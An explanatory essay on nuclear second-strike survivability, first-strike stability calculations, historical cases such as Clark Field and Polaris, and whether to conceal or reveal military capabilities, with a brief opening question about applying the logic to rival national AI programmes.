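# Visibly survivable nuclear forces and the incentive to strike first

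## What do second strike, survivability and preemption mean?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking, or from some other hostile act, by leading it to expect a penalty, usually nuclear retaliation, that outweighs the gain. A state can retaliate only with weapons that still work after the opponent has attacked. From the 1950s, American strategists including Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling therefore argued that both sides would have less reason to attack first if a nuclear force could survive a surprise attack and the opponent knew it.

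People have questioned whether a visibly survivable nuclear force lowers an opponent's incentive to strike first for as long as the argument has been made. A newer question is whether the argument also applies to artificial intelligence. Some writers on AI expect governments to consider sabotaging or bombing a rival's national AI programme before it gives the rival an overwhelming advantage. If the programme's builders could show that no such attack would stop it, rivals might drop the idea, as nuclear-armed states supposedly do. They might also conclude that nothing was left to restrain the builders.

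### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A state that opened a war by destroying cities but left the other side's missiles alone would not be attempting a first strike in the strategists' sense, even though it fired first. Counterforce means aiming at weapons and command systems rather than cities. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a first strike would be suicidal as long as two nuclear powers can each do unacceptable damage in a second strike.

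An attacker could try to prevent a second strike by destroying the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. According to Lalwani, an attacker could also disable the communications that carry the launch order, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim can still fire. Even an undamaged missile is unusable if the launch order never reaches it. Survivability therefore means the share of a force expected to remain usable after the best attack an opponent could mount. That share depends on the opponent, so it can fall when the opponent buys better missiles, even if the force itself hasn't changed.

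First-strike stability exists when neither side would gain enough from striking first to do so in a crisis. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) define it by perception, as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first. Working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, they compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked the opponent's strike. They concluded that merely cutting the two arsenals would do little for stability and might even reduce it, because the types of weapon and the way each side deployed them mattered more than the totals.

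Suppose, for example, that each side has 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. Twenty missiles could then destroy a hundred, giving the side that fires first a huge advantage. If each side instead put its thousand warheads on a thousand single-warhead missiles, each in its own silo, an attacker would need two thousand warheads, twice what it has.

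### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the opponent is about to attack. The usual example is the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel began by attacking Egypt and then Syria to avert a coordinated assault by its neighbours. According to *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND monograph on American policy, this conflict is arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war in a century.

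Preventive attacks, which a state launches because it expects its opponent to become more dangerous later, are less rare. In 1914 German leaders thought a major European war was inevitable. They also thought that Russia's industrial growth would soon make it too powerful to defeat, while their own main ally, Austria-Hungary, grew weaker. Fighting that year therefore looked better to them than fighting several years later. They overestimated how fast Russia was developing, but their fear of its growth still helped push them into war.

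A survivable nuclear force does more to ease the fear behind a preemptive attack than the fear behind a preventive one, and this difference is central to much of the dispute over AI programmes. A preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, so its motive is only as strong as the difference between those outcomes. If its own forces would survive the expected blow, it can wait to see whether the blow comes. If the opponent's forces would survive as well, hitting them first achieves little. A preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later because it fears the strength its rival will have in five or ten years. A survivable force offers it some comfort, since it expects to be able to retaliate then too. But the force does not stop the rival from growing richer, gaining allies or developing a weapon that would make today's secure force insecure.

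Preemption and prevention also require different knowledge. A government considering preemption has to judge whether visible preparations mean that the opponent has committed itself to attack. For prevention, it has to forecast capabilities that do not yet exist. *Striking First* sensibly argues that the less certain the opponent's attack is, the less weight the advantage of going first deserves. A state facing a distant danger can usually wait and preempt later if the danger grows.

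A preventive attack can come under the same time pressure as a preemptive one. When Israel was deciding whether to bomb Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981, it perceived a threat that was still years away but believed it would soon lose the chance to remove it. Strategists call a period when an attack could still succeed, but soon will not, a closing window.

### How a force survives an attack

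Hardening, in the broad sense, covers everything a state does to protect a force, including burial, dispersal, duplication, concealment and better security. The main nuclear powers combine these measures differently. Since the early 1960s the United States has kept a "triad" of bombers, land-based intercontinental missiles and missile submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the triad arose because each of the armed services wanted a share of the nuclear arsenal. The strategic rationale came later. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks.

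The fullest public comparison of ways to protect a missile is still the US Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), which assessed thirty schemes, including airships and railways. The Department published it to explain why it had already chosen to hide a new missile, the M-X, among thousands of shelters. That gives readers some reason to doubt its verdicts on the rejected schemes, but less reason to doubt the physics it sets out.

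**Bombers** are fragile and stand at airfields whose positions are known. To survive an attack, they must take off before it arrives. Crews on alert do so when sensors detect an attack, and commanders can call them back if the alarm proves false, which they cannot do with a missile. This depends on warning. Missiles fired from the other side of the world give half an hour at most, and missiles fired from a submarine offshore give much less. An attack that blinds the sensors, or that they were never designed to notice, catches the aircraft on the ground. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones, without using missiles or nuclear weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that satellite pictures showed seven Tu-95 bombers destroyed. Russia has since gathered most of its remaining Tu-95s at one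 base in the Far East and scattered its newer Tu-160s.

**Silos**, by contrast, keep missiles in a fixed place, inside a concrete and steel shaft that the attacker has to hit almost exactly. Engineers measure blast resistance in pounds per square inch (psi) above the surrounding air pressure. According to the US Department of Defense, a one-megaton explosion destroys targets built to withstand only 1 psi across an area of 441 square miles. For targets built to withstand 1,000 psi, that area shrinks to about three-tenths of a square mile, some 1,500 times smaller.

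Silos are vulnerable to accurate warheads. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that a warhead from an American submarine had roughly a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. An attacker aiming one warhead at each of 200 silos would therefore destroy about 18 at the older accuracy and about 180 at the newer one. A second warhead on each silo would raise the 180 to 198 if the misses were independent, but they would not be if every missile of a type shared a fault. Land-based missiles became accurate sooner. In 1980 the Pentagon was already warning that new Soviet ones would soon be able to destroy any fixed target in the United States.

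Once concrete is no longer enough to protect missiles, a country can hide them among many shelters. An attacker who cannot tell which shelters are full has to attack them all. If one M-X missile were hidden among twenty shelters and the attacker aimed two warheads at each shelter, the attacker would use forty warheads to destroy the missile's ten. Congress approved a version of this plan with 4,600 shelters, but the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981.

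Another remedy is to fire the missiles before the incoming warheads arrive, which the US Department of Defense called launch under attack. It costs nothing extra and adds to an attacker's doubts. But it gives a president only a few minutes to decide, based on data from sensors that the attacker would have tried to jam or destroy. The department judged it a good tactic to keep available but a poor strategy to depend on.

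**Mobile launchers** are weaker than silos but harder to locate. A truck cannot carry as much concrete as a silo has, so a nuclear explosion miles away may wreck it, and the attacker does not need to know its exact position. The attacker can saturate the whole area where the trucks might be, or follow them by satellite and surround each one's last known position with enough explosions to catch it whichever way it has driven. To survive saturation, vehicles able to withstand about 5 psi of blast pressure needed more than 400,000 square miles to roam in, and vehicles built for 20 psi needed 90,000.

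How missile trucks are kept in peacetime matters as much as the area they can spread over. Under one American plan, the trucks would stay at 16 bases until a warning came, then leave in 375 convoys along 45,000 miles of road. Few would survive unless they left at least two hours before the attack, while five hours was enough. The planners also saw that Soviet observers who noticed the convoys leaving would know that an attack could succeed only within the next hour or two. Sending the trucks out to protect them would therefore have given the Soviets a reason to attack before that chance passed. Constant patrols avoid this problem but put nuclear missiles in ordinary traffic. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, said in the same interview with 80,000 Hours that Americans would not have accepted this.

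Russia accepts that drawback and also protects the trucks in other ways. At least five of its road-mobile missile divisions have a laser called Peresvet, whose official purpose is to cover their manoeuvres. Kristensen and colleagues think this may mean the laser is also meant to blind spy satellites.

**Submarines** have the best place to hide. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar and almost every other form of electromagnetic sensing, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, and it has to be picked out from shipping and other noise. Designers have also spent decades making propellers and machinery quiet. Winter-Levy mentioned that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other boat.

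Missile submarines are vulnerable once detected. An enemy submarine may find one leaving port and trail it, or listening devices may detect it in a narrow passage on the way to open ocean. Both happened to Soviet crews in the Cold War. Some boats are always in harbour, where they can't hide. The United States has 14 missile submarines and expects about two to be in overhaul. Russia has 13, and typically one from each of its two classes is under repair. A crew at sea also has to receive the order to fire, so an attack on communications could prevent even an undetected boat from firing.

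The Pentagon argued for keeping several kinds of force on the grounds that they share no common weakness. More accurate missiles threaten silos but don't help an opponent find submarines, and a breakthrough in underwater listening would make silos no more vulnerable. An opponent who has to work on defeating every kind of force at once also makes slower progress on each.

Silos and submarines differ most in how they survive an attack. Silos are hard to conceal. Kristensen and colleagues follow construction at individual Russian silos on commercial satellite images, and a hostile government can presumably see more. Silos therefore have to be protected by their strength, or by there being more silos and shelters than the attacker has warheads to use on them. A submarine relies mainly on concealment. It withstands far less blast than a silo, and each boat carries a large part of the force, with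 16 missiles on a Russian boat and 20 on an American one. If an attacker finds the boat, all of them are lost. But if the attacker misses just one boat, it may face retaliation with as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure. A government can tell an opponent where its silos are and how strong they are without making them much easier to destroy, but revealing the position of a submarine on patrol would remove its main protection.

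## Why would a force that survives attack reduce the incentive to strike first?

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that to deter an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it". He saw no use in counting each side's weapons before a war, because the attacker would aim at those weapons. Most Western writers on nuclear war in the 1950s thought elaborate protection for nuclear forces hardly necessary, a view he called a dangerous mistake. They argued that once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, neither could attack without committing suicide.

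Soon after Hiroshima, the Yale analyst Bernard Brodie wrote that America's most vital step was to guarantee that it could retaliate, as quoted in *Nuclear Deterrence*, a set of 2025 lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101. Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND later asked whether American bombers would survive an attack to retaliate. In 1956 a RAND report concluded that Soviet bombers, missiles or both could destroy the planned American bomber force, whose targets were few, soft and poorly defended. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* called an invulnerable bomber force a deterrent and a vulnerable one "an urgent invitation".

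The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. In reply, Wohlstetter imagined the bombers at ten separate places, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater. The chance that even one bomber would survive was still about one in a million. The attacker could send a thousand missiles at each bomber, so each missile would need less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying its target to produce those odds.

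Wohlstetter thought a retaliatory force had to meet six requirements, and surviving the attack was only one of them. The force had to operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents. If it survived an attack, someone had to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles then needed enough range to reach the enemy, and they had to get past its defences and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or dispersed.

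A weapon that does well at one obstacle often does badly at another. The Polaris missile submarine, which the US Navy was still developing, would be hard to find but hard to send orders to, and its small missiles could carry fewer decoys to confuse the enemy's defences. Dispersing bombers helped them survive, but each new base cost much more than the extra missile an enemy needed to destroy it. Wohlstetter estimated that a bomber squadron and its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that might destroy it on the ground cost perhaps $16 million. Even after he allowed for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

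### The bombers at Clark Field

The United States had already seen an attacker destroy a force meant to deter it. In 1941 the War Department sent its new heavy bomber, the B-17, to the Philippines. According to *The Reinforcement of the Philippines*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, supporters of the move argued that the bombers would deter Japan from advancing southward. *Disaster in the Philippines* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) notes that they could reach the southern tip of Japan. The Japanese airfields on Formosa, now Taiwan, were well within their range, but the bombers' main base, Clark Field, was also within range of the Japanese aircraft there.

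On the morning of 8 December, a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, each side feared that the other would catch its aircraft on the ground. Fog had delayed the Japanese take-off from Formosa. *The First Days of War*, another chapter of the Army history, describes how a false report of approaching B-17s led the Japanese to hand out gas masks. The American air commander, Lewis Brereton, wanted to bomb Formosa but received authority only late in the morning. His B-17s had been circling without bombs so that an attack would not catch them on the ground. They landed to load, and when the Japanese arrived soon after noon, all but one were lined up on the field. By the end of the day, 17 of the 35 B-17s in the Philippines remained, and the Japanese had lost seven fighters.

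According to Nuclear Policy 101, the aircraft were parked in lines partly to keep the taxiways clear for a quick departure. This made them readier to strike but also easier to destroy. A few days earlier, Brereton had moved two squadrons of bombers to Mindanao, hundreds of miles to the south, and those aircraft survived.

*Remember Pearl Harbor*, a 1983 U.S. Naval Institute article, argues that American deterrence failed because it made a preemptive strike attractive to Japan. This argument explains Japan's choice of targets better than its decision to go to war. Japan wanted the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia, and it attacked the Philippines to protect its advance towards them. If all the B-17s had been out of reach, Japan might still have gone to war, but it could not have destroyed half the bomber force in an afternoon. Japanese commanders feared an American raid on Formosa,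 although it would probably have failed because more than 500 Japanese aircraft were waiting there.

### Counting what is left

For nuclear forces, the same comparison involves probabilities. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, each in its own silo, and an attacker aims two warheads at every silo. If each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, a silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving both, so about 40 missiles would remain.

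If the same country also has 20 submarines at sea with 16 missiles each, and the attacker can't find any of them, the submarines add 320 missiles, for a total of 360. The table shows what happens if the attacker's warheads are better or worse than expected, or if the attacker sinks five of the submarines.

| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silo missiles left | With 20 submarines | With 15 submarines |
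|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 160 | 480 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 360 | 280 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 330 | 250 |

If the country had only silos, an attacker who raised each warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 0.6 to 0.9 would cut the surviving force from 160 missiles to 10. With all the submarines at sea, the same improvement would cut the surviving force by less than a third, and the attacker could buy more accurate missiles for years and still face retaliation with hundreds of warheads.

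Wohlstetter warned against assuming that doubt about such figures deters by itself, because the attacker and the defender have different doubts. The attacker knows more about its own missiles than the defender does, can study the defender's weaknesses for years, and chooses when to strike.

If 85 per cent of the 360 surviving missiles worked and 90 per cent of those got past the attacker's defences, about 275 would reach their targets. Failures of individual missiles average out, but an attack that cuts off the government could prevent all the missiles from being launched. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the order gets through, the attacker has a one in five chance of facing no retaliation at all.

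The amount of retaliation needed to deter an attacker depends on how much damage the attacker would accept. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well. He could imagine Soviet leaders accepting smaller losses if the alternative looked worse. An attacker could also try to reduce the damage with missile defences and shelters. In the 1960s Glenn Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, studied for the Pentagon whether the United States could protect itself this way. He found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defences with a larger attack, for less than they cost to build. His memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, credits this finding with moving American policy away from limiting damage and towards a secure second strike.

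### The fear of being struck first

The fear that drives a preemptive attack can grow when each side knows that the other feels it too. Thomas Schelling called this problem "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He pictured a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

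A simple calculation shows when this fear becomes dangerous. Suppose a government loses nothing if peace holds, F in a war it starts, and a larger amount, S, in a war that begins with its rival's attack. If it believes the rival will strike with probability q, waiting has an expected loss of q × S, while striking first has a certain loss of F. Striking first therefore has the smaller expected loss when q is greater than F/S.

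If the rival's forces are vulnerable, a first strike would destroy most of them. F might then be 20 and S 100, which makes the threshold 0.2. A government that saw more than one chance in five of being attacked would do better to attack. If the rival's forces can survive and retaliate, F might be 95. The threshold rises to 0.95, and the government would do better to wait unless it is almost sure that an attack is coming.

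Daniel Ellsberg (1960) worked out a more general version of this threshold at RAND, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, and called it the critical risk. His version allows peace to bring a loss of its own, P, which makes the threshold (F − P)/(S − P). A government that is losing a limited war, or facing revolts among its allies, might set P at 10. If its rival's forces were vulnerable, its threshold would then fall from 0.2 to 0.11. If P reached 20, the threshold would be zero, and striking would look no worse than peace even if the rival were certain not to attack. With F at 95, either value of P would lower the threshold only from 0.95 to 0.94.

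Ellsberg also looked at how much better waiting is than striking, a margin of F − qS when peace brings no loss. If a government sees a 5 per cent chance of attack, the margin is 15 when F is 20, and 90 when F is 95. He expected a government with a large margin to take more care over false alarms, hasty decisions and unauthorised actions by its own officers, since a mistaken attack would leave it so much worse off than waiting.

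The fear becomes reciprocal when neither government knows what sort of leaders it faces. Suppose both governments have a threshold of 0.2, and each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other's leaders have already decided on war. That is not enough to make an ordinary government strike. But suppose each also thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the other's leaders are unusually confident in a first strike and put F at only 8. Such leaders would attack at any risk above 0.08, so the 10 per cent chance would be enough. The total risk is then 25 per cent, which is above 0.2, so an ordinary government should strike too, even if both governments want peace.

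Survivable forces stop the chain near its start. If even the most confident leaders must put F at 90, a 10 per cent risk does not lead them to strike first, and nobody else has to fear that it will. Ellsberg therefore suggested that the interaction Schelling described matters most when both sides' thresholds are low.

### Why each side gains from the other's security

A rival's survivable forces raise F/S by increasing F, and a government's own survivable forces raise it by reducing S. For example, S might fall from 100 to 80 if the enemy spared the government's cities for fear of retaliation. With F still at 20, that would raise the threshold only from 0.2 to 0.25. On these figures, a government's own submarines reduce its incentive to strike first much less than its rival's submarines do.

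Survivable missiles give a government time to find out whether a warning of attack is real. A government that expects to lose its missiles in an attack must fire them on warning alone or risk never firing them. *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (1960), Wohlstetter's article for what is now Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes testimony to Congress by General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force. Power imagined a call at 2:30 in the morning reporting that radar had detected a thousand missiles about twelve minutes away. He would send up his bombers, which he could recall, but he would not fire his missiles, because the operator might call back two or three minutes later to apologise and say the blips had vanished. The missiles would therefore have to "ride out the attack", so they needed hardened sites.

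In *The Question of National Defense* (1959), Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, argued that each superpower should want the other's retaliatory force to be invulnerable. Suppose that American missiles are secure and Soviet ones are not. Soviet leaders can see that the United States would lose only 20 by striking first, so they have reason to expect an attack in a crisis. They may respond by preparing to fire on warning or by letting local commanders decide whether to launch. A faulty Soviet radar would then put Americans in more danger than if the Soviet missiles were secure. Ellsberg similarly argued that one way to make a Soviet attack less likely was to make Soviet leaders more confident that they could deter an American one.

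Adding retaliatory weapons can therefore increase the incentive to strike first. In the late 1950s the United States was arranging to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, on fixed sites that a Soviet attack could easily destroy. A planned Soviet first strike would eliminate most of them, so they would barely raise the Soviet F. If the United States struck first, all of them would be available, and the Soviet S would rise sharply. As an illustration, if F rose from 20 to 22 and S from 100 to 140, the Soviet threshold would drop from 0.2 to 0.16. The missiles would also make an American first strike more effective, which would give Soviet leaders more reason to expect one. Ellsberg described the same effects. He preferred submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles, as long as they did not add much to America's ability to strike first.

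Some strategists did not want to give up that ability. Herman Kahn, also at RAND, argued that the Soviet Union would avoid extreme provocations if the United States could answer them with a good enough first strike. On this view, a survivable Soviet force would weaken America's promise to defend its allies. Ellsberg rejected the policy. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, later judged that people had exaggerated the conflict, since neither superpower was anywhere near being able to disarm the other. The threat to use nuclear weapons for an ally therefore depended mainly on a willingness to make even a limited attack, which could hit a military base or power grid just as well as missile silos.

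Kent and David Thaler turned the comparison between going first and going second into an index of first-strike stability. In the form that analysts usually quote, one divides the cost of striking first by the cost of being struck first for each side, and multiplies the two ratios:

index = (F/S for one side) × (F/S for the other side)

An index near 1 means neither side gains much by striking first. Two ratios of 0.2 give an index of 0.04, and two ratios of 0.95 give 0.90. The index makes it easy to compare pairs of forces, but it can hide a large difference between the two sides' incentives. Ratios of 0.95 and 0.2 give 0.19, as do two ratios of about 0.44, but in the first case one government has almost nothing to gain from attacking while the other still has a strong incentive to attack.

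### Leaders who do not calculate

All these calculations assume that a government knows F and S, holds a definite belief about q, and chooses the option with the lower expected loss. Ellsberg did not think governments were so orderly. He noted that the figures for Soviet losses were American guesses, and that Soviet leaders might act on impulse or lose control of their subordinates. He offered the model as "a machine for asking useful questions".

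F falls if an attacker thinks it might destroy the victim's command system. Suppose the attacker expects a loss of 95 if the victim retaliates and 5 if the order to retaliate never gets through. If it thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of blocking the order, its expected F is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 5 = 68. The threshold then falls from 0.95 to 0.68, even though the submarines are as well hidden as before. A country can reduce this danger by letting submarine crews fire without a code from the government. Davis noted in 1989 that American crews could do so, under strict controls. But this also increases the risk that someone fires without authority.

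Wohlstetter saw a similar trade-off in other ways of protecting a force. Keeping weapons on higher alert, spreading them out and moving them around made a deliberate attack less attractive but accidents more likely. In 1958, American B-47 bombers had accidents at Sidi Slimane in Morocco and at Florence, South Carolina. He favoured arrangements such as the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure. Bombers that took off on a warning would turn back unless they received an order to go on, so a radio failure after a false alarm would not send them on to attack.

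Davis doubted that leaders in a nuclear crisis would reason this way. He drew on history, fiction and war games to write short stories in which a leader plausibly ends up ordering a first strike. He then compared the stories with psychologists' findings about common errors of judgment, and sorted the paths to a first strike into a decision model. In most of these paths, the leader acted out of desperation and fatalism. He might believe that total war had become inevitable, that the enemy would almost certainly go first, or that striking first was his only chance of survival, however small. Davis thought such leaders would act more from compulsion than in response to incentives.

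Several ordinary habits of thought could bring a leader to this point. People tend to ignore unlikely events and to exaggerate the merits of the option they already favour and the faults of the others. They may see an opponent as purely malevolent, and they find it hard to accept news that contradicts their beliefs. Davis expected a leader under stress to focus on the worst that could follow from waiting and the best that could follow from attacking, whereas a peacetime analyst would use the average. But he also thought the worldliness of political leaders would restrain them, since they are seldom overawed by technical military calculations and place enormous value on avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country.

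No government has launched a nuclear first strike against a nuclear-armed opponent, so nobody can test these stories against real cases. Davis called his study a think piece and said that his models could not be validated. The study shows how leaders might come to strike first, but not how often they would. It also exposes a weakness in the F/S calculation. Fatalism amounts to believing that q is 1. A leader who is certain of being attacked expects to lose 100 by waiting and 95 by striking, so the model favors striking even when the other side's forces are survivable. The threshold reaches 1 only if striking first brings no advantage.

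Davis therefore thought analysts gave too much weight to the vulnerability of weapons, although he still wanted survivable forces and communications. He put at least as much weight on avoiding crises, because a small risk adds up over repeated crises. If each crisis carried a 1 per cent chance of a first strike, fifty independent crises would carry about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. He also wanted governments to revise war plans that relied on destroying the enemy's leadership quickly, since such plans were more likely to succeed in a first strike than in a second. He wanted war games and briefings, held long before any crisis, to teach future leaders that even a successful first strike would not save their country.

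## Why must the rival know, and how much can safely be shown?

A government deciding whether to strike first acts on its beliefs about the other side's forces, which may be wrong. A secret retaliatory force can still devastate an attacker, but it cannot deter one. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows this mistake. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, and a rogue American general orders an attack before Moscow has told anyone about it. The president's adviser, Dr. Strangelove, protests that a doomsday machine has no point if it is kept secret, and the Soviet ambassador replies that his premier was going to announce it on Monday. Shapley (1993), in *Promise and Power*, her biography of the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, traces the idea for the machine to Herman Kahn of RAND, who thought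 it was technically feasible but a terrible idea.

McNamara made the same point in a 1962 interview with the journalist Stewart Alsop, which the CIA (1962) copied for its files. He said that a country needs enough power to support its policy and must know that it has that power. The other side must know this too, and must believe that the country would use that power.

Suppose again that a government expects to lose 100 if its rival attacks first, 20 if it strikes first at a vulnerable rival, and 95 if it strikes first at a rival that can retaliate. The rival has a survivable force but has hidden it perfectly. The government sees a 30 per cent chance that the rival will attack, so its expected loss from waiting is 30. It expects to lose only 20 by striking first, so it attacks and loses 95. If a rumour had persuaded the government that there was even a 20 per cent chance that the hidden force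 existed, the expected loss from attacking would have been 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 20 = 35, and the government would have waited.

A rumour of a hidden force deters less in a worse crisis. If the government sees an 80 per cent chance of being attacked, waiting has an expected loss of 80, and the government must be more than 80 per cent sure that the hidden force exists before waiting looks better than striking first. Hints that deter an attacker in quiet times may therefore fail in a severe crisis.

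A country with vulnerable missiles gets the protection of a survivable force for as long as its rival believes the missiles would survive. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study of American competition with China and Russia, suggests that the United States might hint at weapons it does not have to undermine its opponents' confidence. Observers can also misjudge a force without being lied to. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the decks of their warships, while American designers put better missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked invincible but would probably have lost a battle.

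Bluffing about survivability is dangerous because, if the bluff fails, the rival learns that the force is vulnerable and that its owner has been worried about it. By then the rival may also have built weapons to match ones the owner only pretended to have.

### Conceal or reveal

A government may have good reason to hide a real capability. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) examines clandestine capabilities, which work only while the opponent is unaware of them. Unlike a tank, a program that exploits a flaw in the enemy's software may stop working once the enemy learns of the flaw and repairs it. If the owner keeps such a capability secret, the opponent underestimates the owner and may start a war it would otherwise have avoided. Proving the capability exists may mean losing it, and the opponent may not believe a claim made without proof.

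Most scholars had concluded that states would nearly always keep clandestine military capabilities hidden. Green and Long thought this was right for war but too simple for a long peacetime rivalry. Long explained why in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that published their article. In a major war, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a secret weapon and make its opponent back down, but the opponent can then fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. In peacetime, a state has time to gain something lasting from revealing a capability, for example by influencing what its opponent builds.

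Whether revealing a capability is worth the risk then depends on how many other ways the state has of doing the same job and how quickly the opponent could respond.

| | The opponent could counter it quickly | The opponent would need years to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no other way to do the job | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| The state has several other ways | Depends on the case | Reveal |

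Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) had already described one capability that the United States hid and another that it revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because it would have been very valuable in a war and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This disclosure was less risky because the United States had other ways of listening and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change of codes and procedures.

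A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that it had aircraft that were hard to detect by radar, and apparently fed Soviet spies false details of the technology. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat the aircraft. This suggests that the secret survived, but it isn't evidence that the aircraft made Soviet leaders more cautious. Green and Long say only that they may have.

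Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track many of these submarines, which also gave it warning of Soviet preparations for war. American officials thought they had no good substitute for this ability and that the Soviets could easily counter it, so they kept it very secret. John Walker, a US Navy man spying for Moscow, then revealed it to the Soviets. The Soviets built missiles with a longer range and moved their submarines closer to home, where other forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find them, and American admirals discussed this openly in Congress because they believed the Soviets would struggle to build very quiet submarines however much they knew.

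The change from secrecy to openness fits the theory, but one history with two periods can't show how much each consideration mattered. The case also shows that a government deciding what to reveal may misjudge its opponent's ability to respond. American officials in the 1960s expected the Soviets to respond easily, yet Long describes the redesign of the Soviet missile submarine force as hugely expensive and slow. To forecast a response, a government has to predict its opponent's engineering, budgets and bureaucratic quarrels.

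David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised another danger in an exchange with Green and Long, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020). A state that reveals a capability may help others acquire it. An opponent that learns how American sonar works can make its submarines quieter, but it can also build similar sonar and hunt American submarines. Green and Long's two considerations partly cover this danger, since an opponent that can quickly counter a technology can often quickly copy it. They apply less well when the technology is copied by a third country that the revelation was never meant to impress.

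However, a country may welcome a rival copying its retaliatory force. If Morgenstern was right that each superpower gains when the other's missiles are secure, the United States lost little when the Soviet Union copied its missile submarines. It would have lost much more if the Soviet Union had copied its methods of finding submarines.

### Showing the submarine but not its position

Missile submarines ease the trade-off between deterring an attacker and helping it, because the two depend on different facts. A state can deter an attacker by showing that the boats exist, that their missiles work when fired from underwater, and that some of them are always at sea. To destroy them, the attacker would need to know where they are and what they sound like. A flaw in an opponent's software is different, because revealing it as proof of a threat also tells the opponent what to repair.

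Showing what a missile submarine can do also gives some clue to where it is. A missile's range limits the waters from which it can reach its targets, so publishing the range helps an enemy decide where to search. The first Polaris missiles could fly about 1,200 nautical miles, so the boats had to stay fairly close to the Soviet Union. The owner also can't prove the most important claim, that nobody can find the boats. The rival knows better than the owner how well its own searches are going, and a crew may not realise that another submarine is following it. The rival becomes convinced mostly through its own failure to find the boats.

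In 1960 the US Navy showed publicly that its Polaris missile worked. On 20 July the submarine *George Washington* fired the first Polaris from underwater, near Cape Canaveral, Florida. According to the website EB Landing, its commanding officer reported to President Eisenhower, "Polaris from out of the deep to target. Perfect." The boat's second crew fired two more missiles ten days later. *SSBN force celebrates 60 years of strategic deterrence* (Perez, 2020) reports that the *George Washington* left on its first patrol on 15 November with 16 missiles and was the first of 41 such submarines that the Navy launched by 1966.

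The patrol and its length were public knowledge. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS George Washington (SSBN-598)* gives the length as 66 days under water. After its second patrol, the boat moved to a base at Holy Loch in Scotland and made classified patrols near the Soviet coast for the next few years. The Navy had shown that the missile worked and that a crew could stay submerged for two months, without telling the Soviets where to find the boat.

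The clearest sign that Soviet leaders believed Polaris was a real threat is that their navy ordered two large helicopter carriers, the *Moskva* and the *Leningrad*, to hunt missile submarines, and expanded its own missile submarine fleet. The navy would hardly have spent so much on hunting a weapon it thought was a bluff. This doesn't show that the Soviets found Polaris reassuring.

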